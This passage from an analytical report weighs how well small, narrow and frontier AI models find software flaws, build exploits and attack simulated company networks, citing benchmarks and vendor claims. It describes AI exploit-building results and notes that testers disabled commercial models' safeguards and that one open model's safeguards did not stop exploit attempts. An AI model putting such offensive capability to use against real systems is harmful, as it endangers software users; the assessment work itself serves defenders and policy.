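The easiest version of the job is to judge code that someone else has picked out. The model sees the thermometer's message-handling function and says whether it is vulnerable, or it is told the type of flaw in the program and names the file that contains it. A good score on such a test doesn't show that the model could find the flaw unaided. But a model that can't tell flawed code from safe code when shown both will need a lot of help from its harness.

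### Two error rates

A model's detection rate is the share of flawed functions it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of safe functions it flags. Users can't work out from these rates alone how many of the model's reports are right, because that also depends on how common flaws are.

Suppose a program has 100,000 functions, 100 of them flawed, and a model detects 95% of flawed functions and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones. It flags 95 of the flawed functions and 4,995 of the 99,900 sound ones, so fewer than 2% of its reports are right.

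If the false-positive rate falls to 0.5%, the model makes about 500 false reports, and about 16% of its reports are right. Raising the detection rate to 100% would help much less, because it would add only five true reports. For half of the reports to be right, the false-positive rate would have to be just under 0.1%.

Benchmarks tend to hide this problem because they usually contain about as many flawed samples as safe ones. On a test with 100 of each, the same model would make 95 true reports and 5 false ones, so 95% of its reports would be right.

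### AISLE's test

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and described several old flaws that the model had found in widely used software. Fort gave the code containing two of them to eight cheaper models to see how much of the analysis they could reproduce.

One was a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. Like the thermometer flaw, it is a missing length check on data from the network. Fort isolated the function that contains the flaw, told each model that the data and its length came from the network, and asked for an assessment in a single call without tools. All eight models found the flaw and rated its severity high or critical.

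OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which has only 3.6 billion active parameters, was among them. It costs $0.11 per million tokens, so reading 100,000 functions of 1,000 tokens each would cost about $11, plus the cost of its answers. But the context Fort added made the task much easier. In a real search, the model or its harness would have to work out from other files that a stranger controls the length.

The other flaw was 27 years old and came from OpenBSD, another operating system. Explaining it requires connecting a missing check with the way computer arithmetic wraps around when numbers get too large. Fort graded the answers himself, giving OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b an A+ for explaining the whole flaw and proposing essentially the fix that OpenBSD adopted, and Kimi K2 an A− for a partial explanation. He counted the other six models as failures, including Qwen3 32B, which described the code as robust.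 He acknowledges that his prompts often contained hints, such as a suggestion to consider wraparound.

Then a reader, Chase Brower, gave gpt-oss-20b the corrected version of the FreeBSD function, and the model still reported a vulnerability. Fort called this "a very fair test" and ran the flawed and corrected versions through seven of the models, up to three times each. The models found the flaw every time, but they judged the corrected version correctly in only 6 of 19 attempts.

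| Model | Corrected FreeBSD code judged safe | Grade on the OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 3 of 3 | A+ |
| Kimi K2 | 0 of 3 | A− |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0 of 1 | B+ |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0 of 3 | B− |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Not tested | C+ |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0 of 3 | C |
| Codestral 2508 | 1 of 3 | D |
| Qwen3 32B | 2 of 3 | F |

The most common mistake was to argue that a negative length could get past the new check. The code stores the length as an unsigned integer, which can't be negative.

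These results make the eight out of eight much less impressive, since a program that answered "vulnerable" to everything would also have found the FreeBSD flaw. The models did better than that program because they explained the real flaw fairly well. But three of them gave the same verdict on the flawed and fixed versions in every run, so a user couldn't tell from their verdicts whether the code was already fixed. A regulator who tested small models only on flawed code would therefore overrate them. Fort suspects that his prompt encouraged the models to find something, and a few runs on one function can't give a reliable false-positive rate.

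The rankings also changed on other safe code. On the web exercise described earlier, in which the program discards the user's input, gpt-oss-20b was right and gpt-oss-120b was wrong. Of 13 Anthropic models, Fort marked only Opus 4.6 as clearly correct. He concludes that no model is best at every security task. That seems right, although this exercise is one short program that was probably in many models' training data.

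Fort argues that running cheap models on all the code will find more flaws than running one expensive model on parts chosen by guesswork. In the example with 100,000 functions, that would work only if something else removed nearly all the false reports. He agrees, and says this filtering is the job of the system around the model. His company, AISLE, sells such a system, so it benefits from this conclusion.

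None of the eight models was a narrow security model. Codestral is a programming model and the rest are general-purpose. Not all of them were small. DeepSeek R1 has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active. The test shows what a security firm would have to start from before any tuning. Fort didn't test Mythos, so the results don't show how it would have judged the corrected code.

### What fine-tuning teaches

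An obvious remedy is to train a model on thousands of flawed and safe functions. *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) investigated what models learn from this. The researchers took about 24,700 vulnerable C and C++ functions from public datasets and built two training sets. One combined the vulnerable functions with their patched versions, and the other with unrelated safe functions. They fine-tuned five open-weight models of about seven or eight billion parameters on each set.

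The models trained with unrelated safe functions detected 80% to 85% of the vulnerable functions in new samples of the same kind, and wrongly flagged 22% to 30% of the safe ones. But when Huang and colleagues tested them on patched functions, the false-positive rate rose to about 95%. The models had apparently learned to recognise the kind of code in which flaws occur. Such a model might flag any function that copies network data, whether or not the function checks the length.

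The 95% may be too high. Both tests draw on the same pool of vulnerable functions, yet the detection rate also rose, from about 84% to 97%. This may be because the two datasets were split differently into training and test sets, so the models had already seen some of the second test's vulnerable functions in training. A model that had memorised a vulnerable function would probably flag the nearly identical patched version too.

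Even models trained on the patched versions judged only 56% to 58% of the vulnerable and patched functions correctly. A program that always answered "vulnerable" would have done about as well, because 56% of the functions in that dataset are vulnerable.

Huang and colleagues also tried training on examples with added reasoning, written by a stronger model that had seen the right answer. For the models trained with unrelated safe functions, this cut the false-positive rate on patched code to 40–65%, but it also cut the detection rate to 46–69%. These models still flagged vulnerable functions only 3 to 6 percentage points more often than patched ones, compared with 2 to 3 points without the reasoning.

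Training with reasoning did make the models steadier. When Huang and colleagues made harmless changes to the test code, such as renaming a function or adding blank lines, F1 fell by 4 to 7 points for the models trained without reasoning, and mostly by about one point or less for those trained with it.

The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, is an even harder test. Zibaeirad and Vieira (2026), in *Calibration Without Comprehension*, collected the vulnerable and patched code for 417 kernel flaws, 834 samples in all. When a flaw depended on several functions, they kept those functions together. Two reviewers checked the samples. About a quarter of the samples came from 2025, to reduce the chance that the models had seen them in training.

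Guessing would score 50% on these samples. Zibaeirad and Vieira tested eight models without extra tuning, and the best, CodeLlama, scored 52.1%. Several others scored close to 50%, but for opposite reasons. On the older samples, DeepSeek-R1 flagged 96% of the vulnerable code but labelled only 4.5% of the patched code as safe, while GPT-4.1-mini flagged 6% of the vulnerable code and labelled 94% of the patched code as safe. Telling the models which type of flaw to check for made almost no difference on average.

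Zibaeirad and Vieira then fine-tuned three models on each of five public datasets. None of the 15 tuned models beat the best untuned model. Qwen3-4B's score rose from 12% to between 40% and 50%, mainly because the untuned model had produced no verdict on most samples. All five tuned versions of Llama 3.1-8B did worse than the original, and one rarely produced a verdict. The results for DeepSeek-R1 are hard to interpret because the untuned model had seven billion parameters and the tuned one had 32 billion.

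Fine-tuning did help models name the five types of flaw covered by one of the datasets. Models trained on that dataset improved by 27 to 33 percentage points on those types, which is four or five more samples out of 15. They did no better, or slightly worse, on every other type.

The two studies are good evidence against fine-tuning only a small set of added parameters, as both teams did, but weaker evidence against narrow models in general. The models had no tools, and their training data was poor. Huang and colleagues defend their choice of datasets because more than half of the labels in each are accurate, which is a low standard. Zibaeirad and Vieira checked 281 training samples that overlapped with their own and found that about 30% were labeled with the wrong type of flaw.

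Static analysis, the older alternative, did no better on the kernel. Semgrep, a widely used analyser, found 0.3% of the older flaws and none of those from 2025.

### A better result from a vendor

Dahiya and colleagues report much better results for their company's defence model, the one built from an open model with 80 billion parameters. They tested it on 150 functions in C, Java and Python from the test data for VulnLLM-R, the university model trained on written analyses. It detected 66 of the 78 vulnerable functions and wrongly flagged 7 of the 72 safe ones, a false-positive rate of 9.7%.

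The six general-purpose models in the test, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had false-positive rates between 15% and 46%. OpenAI's Codex 5.3 came closest, detecting 64 flaws and wrongly flagging 11 safe functions. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 detected the most flaws, 72, but wrongly flagged 31 safe functions. On C code, four of the six models found at least 95% of the flaws, but little more than half of their reports were correct.

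SuperIntel had trained its model to answer "safe" when in doubt. This is sensible when searching a large program, because false positives quickly outnumber real flaws, as the base-rate example shows. The model was also faster, taking 2.3 seconds per function on one chip, while Codex took 22.

The lead over Codex is much less certain than Dahiya and colleagues suggest. A difference of four false positives among 72 functions could easily be luck, and with so few safe samples, the defence model's true false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 19%. Its perfect score on Java is probably weak evidence of how it would perform on real software, because VulnLLM-R's Java samples are artificial exercises. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 ran without reasoning, which presumably worsened its results. Dahiya and colleagues also wanted to test Mythos and Claude Opus 4.8 but couldn't complete the runs,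 so the test doesn't compare their model with the frontier models of December 2026.

The table below applies some of these error rates to the program with 100,000 functions, 100 of them flawed.

| Model | Detection rate | False-positive rate | True reports | False reports | Share of reports that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First example | 95% | 5% | 95 | 4,995 | 1.9% |
| Second example | 95% | 0.5% | 95 | 500 | 16% |
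| SuperIntel's defence model | 84.6% | 9.7% | 85 | 9,700 | 0.9% |
| Codex 5.3 | 82.1% | 15.3% | 82 | 15,300 | 0.5% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, tested on unrelated safe code | 84.1% | 21.7% | 84 | 21,600 | 0.4% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3% | 43.1% | 92 | 43,000 | 0.2% |

Fewer than 1% of the defence model's reports would be right here, compared with 90% in the benchmark. Real programs contain many trivial functions that are easier to judge than benchmark samples, so the false-positive rate would probably be lower. But it would have to be more than a hundred times lower for half of the reports to be right. Otherwise, a second step has to confirm them, for example by finding an input that crashes the program.

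### Locating a known type of flaw

Cisco's Antares models have a different job, finding the files that contain a named type of flaw. Cisco released open-weight versions with 350 million and one billion parameters in July 2026. Help Net Security's *Cisco’s open-weight Antares models make vulnerability localization cheaper* reported that a version with three billion parameters would follow, but Vijay and colleagues wrote in August that Cisco was keeping it for internal use.

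In the distillation stage of Antares' training, about 72% of the data was for teaching security knowledge, 15% for teaching code search, and 13% for maintaining general research skills. The reinforcement learning tasks covered 255 types of flaw across nine software ecosystems, including Python and JavaScript.

Cisco also built the benchmark, which has 500 tasks from 290 real projects. In each task, the model receives a general description of a type of flaw and can run up to 15 commands, as in training. For the thermometer, the description would explain that some programs write outside the memory reserved for a piece of data. The model would then have to find the message-handling file among 400. Such a description gives less help than a security advisory, which usually says something about the particular flaw.

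In the results below, the first score column gives F1 averaged over the tasks, and the other two give the averages of its components, precision and recall.

| Model or tool | F1 | Share of named files that were right | Share of flawed files found |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest reasoning setting | 0.229 | 31% | 22% |
| Antares-3B | 0.223 | 30% | 22% |
| Antares-1B | 0.209 | 26% | 22% |
| GLM-5.2 (753 billion parameters) | 0.186 | 23% | 19% |
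| Antares-350M | 0.135 | 14% | 18% |
| Semgrep | 0.086 | 9% | 16% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.069 | 10% | 6% |

Antares-3B practically tied with GPT-5.5 and scored three times as high as gpt-oss-120b, its main teacher. Most of the gain came from distillation, which raised the model's score from almost zero to 0.198, and reinforcement learning added the rest. This is strong evidence that a small model can match a much larger one on a task it has been trained on. The results probably differ from those of the fine-tuning studies because Antares was trained to search a program and check what it found, while most of the models in those studies were trained only to label code.

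A tie with GPT-5.5 doesn't show parity with the current frontier, because GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra are newer. Nobody outside Cisco can download the model that achieved the tie. GPT-5 scored 0.048, half as much as the smaller GPT-5 Mini, so some general-purpose models may have struggled with Cisco's harness rather than with the security work. The limit of 15 commands doesn't seem to have lowered GPT-5.5's score much, though, since Vijay and colleagues found that it did only slightly better with 30 and much worse with 100.

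Even the best scores are low, and they depend heavily on the size of the program. Antares-1B reached an F1 of 0.843 on the 20 tasks with less than 100 kilobytes of code. Antares-3B scored below 0.04 on the most complex quarter of the tasks. GPT-5.5 did better than Antares on the 223 of 500 tasks with programs larger than 10 megabytes.

Antares has a clear cost advantage. Antares-3B finished all 500 tasks in about 15 minutes on a single H100 chip, for less than a dollar. GLM-5.2 took about 50 minutes and cost $12.50, while GPT-5.5 took about five hours and cost $141. Help Net Security puts the cost of GPT-5.5 at roughly 172 times that of Antares. That ratio slightly overstates the difference, because it compares the cost of renting a chip in constant use with retail prices that include the seller's other costs and profit. A team could still afford to run Antares after every change to its code,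 without sending the code to another company.

Locating a flaw in this way is easier than discovering one. Every task in the benchmark contains a flaw of the type the model is looking for, so the model never has to decide whether a flaw exists. The benchmark also has a second phase, in which the code is patched and the right answer is "no vulnerability". Vijay and colleagues did not run that phase, so they give no false-positive rate.

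There is some reason to worry that Antares-1B would report flaws in clean code. It named at least one file in 99.4% of the test tasks, which makes sense because every task contained a flaw. Its reinforcement learning also used only programs with a known flaw, so it got no practice at correctly reporting that a program was clean.

Someone searching a program for unknown flaws doesn't know which types it has, if any. Cisco's software for running Antares can therefore search for each type on a list separately. If the list has 50 types and the program has one flaw, 49 of the searches should find nothing. If Antares-1B named a file as readily as it did in the benchmark, nearly all of those 49 searches would end in a false report. It might name a file less often when nothing in the code looks suspicious, but the benchmark results can't show whether it would.

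Antares should be most useful when someone already knows that a program has a certain type of flaw and needs to find the code to fix. An attacker might want the same help with a flaw that many users haven't patched yet. Cisco's terms forbid offensive use, but they would be hard to enforce against someone running the model on their own computer.

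## Can they search whole codebases and build working attacks?

A system that searches for unknown flaws must choose which of the thermometer's 400 files to read and decide whether a suspected flaw is real. An attacker's system must also build an exploit for the flaw.

### Searching with Mythos Preview

Anthropic's search for vulnerabilities with Claude Mythos Preview started much of the argument about whether this work needs a frontier model. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a fairly simple harness. The model first rated each file in a program from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain an interesting flaw. Many copies then worked in parallel, each on a different file, starting with the highest-rated ones. Each copy was given a short prompt to find a vulnerability and could run the program to test suspected flaws.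 A final copy read the reports and dismissed the trivial ones.

A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings, including the 27-year-old flaw that Fort used in his test. The run that found that flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg, a video library that most large video services rely on, cost about $10,000. They found a 16-year-old flaw that years of fuzzing had missed, although Carlini and colleagues think it would be hard to exploit.

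Anthropic also claimed that its model had found thousands of other serious vulnerabilities. Outsiders could check few of them in April, because developers had fully patched fewer than 1%. Anthropic paid security experts to review 198 of the reports, and their severity ratings matched the model's exactly in 89% of cases. It also published cryptographic fingerprints of some unreleased reports so it can later prove that it hasn't changed them.

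According to Carlini and colleagues, Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities. They attribute them to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. If they are right, a halt on general-purpose frontier training could prevent the next such jump in capabilities, even if the text of the halt never mentioned security.

The best outside check comes from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Mozilla as saying that a search with Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, led to fixes for 22 security flaws in one release of Firefox, and that an early version of Mythos Preview led to fixes for 271 in a later release. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* rates 180 of the 271 as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low.

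The jump from 22 to 271 overstates the difference between the models, because the harness changed too. Between the two searches, Mozilla built its own harness on top of its fuzzing system. The new harness could write and run tests to check each suspected flaw, and Mozilla used it with Opus 4.6 to find many previously unknown flaws. But Mozilla reports that switching to a better model improved the whole process, from finding possible flaws to demonstrating and explaining them.

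Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in April, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. The same harness running other models found about 37 of them, and other methods such as fuzzing found roughly as many. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* quotes Mozilla as saying it had seen no flaw that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. The model's advantage was finding so many flaws so quickly.

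### Can other models find the same flaws?

Fort had shown that much cheaper models could explain some of Anthropic's examples once someone had isolated the code. Ten days after Anthropic's announcement, *Needles and haystacks* (2026), by the static analysis company Semgrep, reported a harder test. Semgrep gave each model the whole file containing the FreeBSD or OpenBSD flaw and asked it to find the vulnerability. It tested three commercial models and two that it counts as open-source, eight times each. According to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the models ran in Claude Code with various tools, much as Mythos Preview had.

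No model gave a completely correct account of either flaw. In 80 whole-file runs, models named the right function as their main finding only three times. In another 18, they mentioned it only as a lesser finding or after starting with a wrong one.

The models did much better when Semgrep gave them only the function. Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised the FreeBSD flaw in every run and Qwen 3.6 Plus in seven of eight, though none explained it fully. Semgrep reports eight failures for DeepSeek R1 on this flaw in its text, but several partial successes in its table. The OpenBSD flaw was harder. Opus 4.6 and Qwen each explained it fully once, and Gemini failed every time. DeepSeek R1 listed all the elements of the flaw in one run but then concluded that the code was safe.

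Semgrep concludes that these models need "extremely revealing hints". That overstates the help needed for the FreeBSD flaw, where the only hint was which function to read. A harness could give a model every function in a program, one at a time. The user would then have to deal with the false positives. Semgrep didn't measure those because it didn't test the corrected code.

The test is also a weak comparison with Mythos Preview, which Semgrep did not run. Anthropic made a thousand runs across OpenBSD, and Carlini and colleagues don't say how many of them were on the relevant file. If a model had a 10% chance of finding the flaw on each attempt, eight attempts would all fail 43% of the time. Semgrep also counted a run as a miss if the model's main finding was in another function, though that function might have had a different real flaw.

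### What whole systems have found

Counting accepted finds in live software avoids some of these problems. In *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, Fort counts only vulnerabilities that have a CVE, a public identification number for a confirmed flaw. His company has more than 200 CVEs.

He reports that AISLE found three in FreeBSD after Anthropic had finished searching it, which equals Anthropic's public total there. The official notice for OpenSSL's April 2026 release credits AISLE with five vulnerabilities and Anthropic with one, which AISLE had reported 63 days earlier. A scan of curl with Mythos produced five reports labelled as confirmed. Curl's developers judged that one was a low-severity vulnerability, one was an ordinary bug and three were false positives.

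Fort describes a later case in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*. In August, curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, wrote that Mythos had reported it could find nothing more and that OpenAI's security product had returned an empty list. AISLE found six more vulnerabilities within days.

These cases are good evidence that Mythos misses real flaws and that a small company can find serious ones without it. They are weaker evidence that AISLE matches Mythos, because Anthropic had far more findings waiting for patches than the public count included. Fort acknowledges that both companies may have private findings, but he doesn't say how much computing power AISLE used to find the flaws it reported.

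They also don't show what a small model can do alone. Fort says AISLE can run on fine-tuned versions of open models, so narrow security models may be part of the system. But he doesn't say which model found which flaw.

Independent researchers have had some success with open-weight models. APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026) describes a researcher's open-source harness that reproduced some of the published finds and discovered new zero-days. It worked with Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and the open-weight GLM 5.1. clearbluejar, a security blog, tested AISLE's approach with an open-weight model on a local computer. Adding a check for whether an attacker could reach the suspicious code reduced the false positives from 30 to 5 and kept the real flaw. However, both open-weight models are general-purpose, and clearbluejar was looking for a flaw that others had already found.

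AISLE's *Attackers Are Using AI to Find Vulnerabilities in Your Code* reports a larger test with 95 vulnerabilities that AISLE had found earlier. The researchers gave each tool the source code and the file to examine. GPT-5.6 luna, the best of the small, cheap language models they chose, found 68% of the vulnerabilities, while the best static analyser found 12.1%. The 68% is much better than the whole-file results in Semgrep's test, but GPT-5.6 luna is a newer model and Semgrep used two showcase flaws. AISLE's choice of flaws also favoured AI, because an AI system had originally found all of them.

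The type of flaw also matters. Semgrep tested tools on web flaws that let one user open another user's records. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here's how they compare to Mythos* ranks Mythos 15th of 17 for the share of known flaws found, behind an open-weight model that cost $4.29 a run. In a comparison with Mythos, Semgrep's own product found 59.9% of the flaws and Mythos found 13.9%, but 80.1% of Mythos's findings were correct, against 57.5% of the product's. The exact ranking is unreliable because Semgrep had another model judge Mythos's answers but used fixed matching rules for most of the others, and because Mythos was running in an Anthropic product that looks for many types of flaw. Still, the result is another reason to doubt that one model is best at every kind of search.

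### Changing only the model

To separate the model's effect from that of the rest of the system, researchers have to change the model and keep the harness the same. *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up*, by Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini, reports a test of this kind at Hacktron, a company that sells AI security testing. The models searched an older version of Fider, an open-source program for collecting user feedback, for 15 flaws that its developers had since patched. The models could not look up the answers, because the patches came out after their training data ended and they had no internet access.

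Eight models ran in Hacktron's harness. For comparison, GPT-5.5 also ran in OpenAI's Codex and Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's Claude Code.

| Model and harness | Flaws found, of 15 | Critical or high-severity flaws found, of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, Hacktron | 11 | 7 |
| Sonnet 4.6, Hacktron | 11 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, Hacktron | 9 | 6 |
| DeepSeek V4 (open-weight), Hacktron | 8 | 6 |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight), Hacktron | 7 | 5 |
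| GPT-5.5, Codex | 7 | 4 |
| Opus 4.8, Hacktron | 6 | 4 |
| Kimi K2.7 (open-weight), Hacktron | 6 | 4 |
| Opus 4.8, Claude Code | 5 | 4 |
| MiniMax M3 (open-weight), Hacktron | 3 | 2 |

Hacktron's harness found four more flaws than Codex when both ran GPT-5.5, and one more than Claude Code when both ran Opus 4.8. Changing the model made a bigger difference, with results ranging from 3 to 11 flaws in the same harness. This is some evidence against Fort's view that the system matters more than the model. But Codex and Claude Code are already good harnesses, and replacing a poor one might have made a bigger difference.

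The test covered only 15 flaws in one small program, so luck could easily explain the difference between GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4. Luck is a less likely explanation for the difference between GPT-5.5 and MiniMax M3. Pedhapati and colleagues don't know why Opus 4.8 did worse than the older Sonnet 4.6. They suspect that its safeguards interfered or that extra reasoning led it to reject real findings.

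One critical flaw, which let an attacker take over accounts without logging in, was so subtle that only GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash found it. Pedhapati and colleagues think that some flaws are too hard for a given model to find, whatever harness it uses. Their scores don't count false positives, so a model could have reported hundreds of nonexistent flaws without lowering its score.

### Narrow models in the search

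All eight models in Hacktron's test were general-purpose, but Microsoft has tried a narrow one. Microsoft's *MAI-Cyber-1-Flash Model Card* describes a security model with five billion active parameters, developed using real software environments where it could run code. The model works inside MDASH, a larger Microsoft system for finding and fixing flaws.

Microsoft's *Introducing MAI-Cyber-1-Flash inside MDASH* reports that MDASH had a 95.95% success rate on CyberGym, compared with 83.2% to 85.6% for four rivals, including Mythos. But MDASH used GPT-5.4, a much more general model, alongside the small MAI-Cyber-1-Flash. Microsoft designed the small model to handle up to 90% of tasks so that the larger one could concentrate on the rest. The remaining tasks could well be the hardest, and the combined score doesn't show how well the small model would do alone. CyberGym's main task is also to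 reproduce a known flaw from a description, which is closer to confirming a flaw than to discovering one.

One narrow model that has been tested by itself is apex-flash-1, which the security company Cantina released in October 2026. It is narrow but large, with 321 billion parameters. Its base is GLM-5.3 Flash, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. GLM-5.3 Flash uses 18 billion parameters at a time, according to NVIDIA's *GLM-5.3 Flash*. MIRI's draft treaty would let Cantina train such a model on 93 billion tokens without approval.

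Cantina reports in its model card that apex-flash-1 solved 40 of 60 tasks kept out of its training data. The untuned base model solved 36, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, a much more general model, solved 43. On these figures, tuning closed more than half of the gap between the base model and Opus 5.

The sample is too small to show that. With 40 successes in 60 tasks, the true success rate could plausibly be anything from 54% to 77%, a range that includes both of the other scores. All three models took the same tasks, which makes the comparison a little more reliable. But even if apex-flash-1 solved everything the base solved plus four more tasks, all four differences would favor the same model by chance one time in eight. Cantina also ran the test and has an interest in the result. The card is better evidence that the base was already good than that tuning improved it.

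### Building exploits

The differences between models are much larger when the task is to build an exploit. Carlini and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 to exploit flaws it had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part of the browser that runs code from websites. It succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. When they repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits and gained partial control in 29 other cases. These exploits would not have taken over a complete browser, because Firefox has further layers of protection.

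Anthropic also runs its models on about 7,000 starting points in roughly a thousand open-source projects and grades the worst crash each run produces on a five-grade scale. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 each produced some 250 to 275 crashes in the two mildest grades and one in the third. Mythos Preview produced 595 in the two mildest grades and took full control of ten fully patched programs, which is the highest grade. Mythos Preview found a serious flaw in a program that keeps cloud customers' virtual machines apart, but it could not build a working exploit for the flaw.

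The British AI Security Institute and its American counterpart (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026) compared Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with the best commercial models on a benchmark of 41 known flaws in the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser. With credit for partial progress, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never reached the final stage, where the attacker can run any code, while the leading commercial models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

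The testers had turned off the commercial models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not get the same help from them. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the exploits.

*Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, from Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, reports a similar result. Kimi K3 made progress on a hard set of research tasks but had no verified successes. It could do relevant research on vulnerabilities but did not produce a proven attack.

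### Attacking a whole network

An attack on a company usually continues after the first exploit. The AI Security Institute tests models on these longer operations using cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with deliberately placed flaws. One range, called "The Last Ones", imitates a company network with about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network.

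AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average, keeping pace with Opus 4.6 until then. AISI can't tell whether it stopped because it lacked the skill for the next step or because it couldn't sustain such a long task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 on a separate set of 70 shorter security tasks, but only matched the older Opus 4.5 on the ranges.

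DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model, had an even larger drop, matching Opus 4.5 on the short tasks but doing worse than Sonnet 4.5 on this range. A full-length attempt cost about $1.19, compared with $46 for GLM-5.2 and $85 for Opus 4.5 or 4.6. AISI considers the range results weaker evidence than the short-task results because it has fewer ranges. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it made no special effort to draw out their best performance.

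Kimi K3 did better when UK AISI and CAISI tested it in the summer of 2026. It reached step 17 on average and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps, and the best two completed the attack in six and seven of their ten attempts.

UK AISI and CAISI conclude from the single success that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone gives it initial access. This conclusion does not extend to well-protected networks, because the range has no defenders, does not penalise a model for setting off alarms, and always contains a route to the end.

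### Where the gap is widest

Companies with competing interests agree that Mythos Preview's biggest advance was in building exploits. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, write that Anthropic's main worry was the model's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks. Semgrep's *Mythos* also ranks the advance in building exploits above the advance in detecting flaws. Fort claims to match Mythos only at finding and fixing flaws, and AISLE doesn't build exploits.

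Anthropic's tests support this view. Mythos Preview caused a little over twice as many mild crashes as Opus 4.6, but built 90 times as many Firefox exploits. The gap in finding flaws is smaller and depends on the type of flaw and the harness, and cheaper systems are sometimes ahead. Confirming a flaw depends heavily on whether the harness can run the program and recognise a crash. When Anthropic used such a check with Opus 4.6, all 112 Firefox bugs it reported were real. The leading commercial models are still ahead in long operations, but Kimi K3 has completed one full attack, so that gap is less absolute than the gap in building exploits.

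The exploit benchmark and the network range tested only large general-purpose models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, which makes it nearly a thousand times the size of Antares-3B. Antares and VulnLLM-R were trained to locate and label flaws, so they would presumably do much worse than Kimi K3 at building exploits and attacking networks.

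However, further training of an existing model can narrow the exploit gap. *ExploitGym* is a benchmark of 898 real flaws that a model must turn into working exploits. noze's *GLM-5.3* reports that Z.ai raised its model's total from 29 solved tasks to 105 through post-training alone. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the company gave the model a larger and more varied set of practice tasks, then delayed releasing the weights because of the cyber risk. GLM-5.3 is a general-purpose model, but a security company could apply the same kind of training to an open-weight base model solely to improve its ability to write exploits.

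## What would defenders lose in a halt that left narrow models alone?

If a halt stopped only frontier training, defenders would keep their fuzzers, static analysers, narrow models and every frontier model already trained. They would lose the help of future frontier models. Their loss is the number of flaws they would have found and fixed with those models, minus the number they would find and fix without them.

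Suppose, for illustration, that the next frontier models would find 1,000 more flaws. If the remaining tools could find 70% of those, the loss would be 300 flaws, and if they could find only 30%, it would be 700. This assumes that defenders fix every flaw they find, which they often don't.

### Why a count of AI finds is too high

Defenders could keep using Mythos Preview during a halt because it has already finished training. They would lose whatever another jump in capability might bring, and the thousands of flaws that Anthropic says Mythos Preview found are only a rough guide to that.

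Different people also find the same flaws. Elektroniktidningen's *New problem* reports that open-source maintainers, who look after a program's code, can receive reports of the same flaw several days in a row. In November 2026 Anthropic sent the curl project 45 claimed vulnerabilities from OSS-Scanner, its service for scanning important open-source code. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg (2026) guesses that someone else would probably have reported them if Anthropic hadn't, since many people now have capable models and harnesses.

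Curl's maintainers confirmed five of the 45 reports as vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and judged 36 to be ordinary bugs. Three weren't bugs at all. In the last case, the suggested change would have created the vulnerability that the report described. Stenberg adds that curl has become stricter about what counts as a vulnerability, so a year earlier the maintainers might have confirmed a few more.

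A simple count also leaves out delay. If the remaining tools find a flaw a year later than a new model would have, defenders still fix it, but users are exposed to it for an extra year.

### How much could the remaining tools find?

Nobody has published a measurement of this share. A researcher would have to run a new frontier model and a good combination of older tools on the same code, with similar budgets, then confirm every finding and count the overlap. Companies mostly publish totals instead. Even a perfect study could cover only existing models, because the ones a halt would prevent haven't been built.

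Fort argues that the share is high. He thinks cheap and open-weight models already make vulnerability discovery widely available, but defenders lack the security expertise and engineering to produce fixes with them. He worries that too much faith in one restricted model would discourage organisations from using the tools they already have.

His best evidence comes from curl. Stenberg (2026), in *A curl audit by Aisle*, credits Fort's company, AISLE, with 35 published vulnerabilities in curl, more than any other group or person has found. AISLE (2026) reports that 28 of the 29 findings it sent in August, after Mythos had found nothing, were valid. But AISLE uses models from several companies, and Stenberg also credits its skilled staff. The curl results show what experts can do with existing models, but they are much weaker evidence about narrow models.

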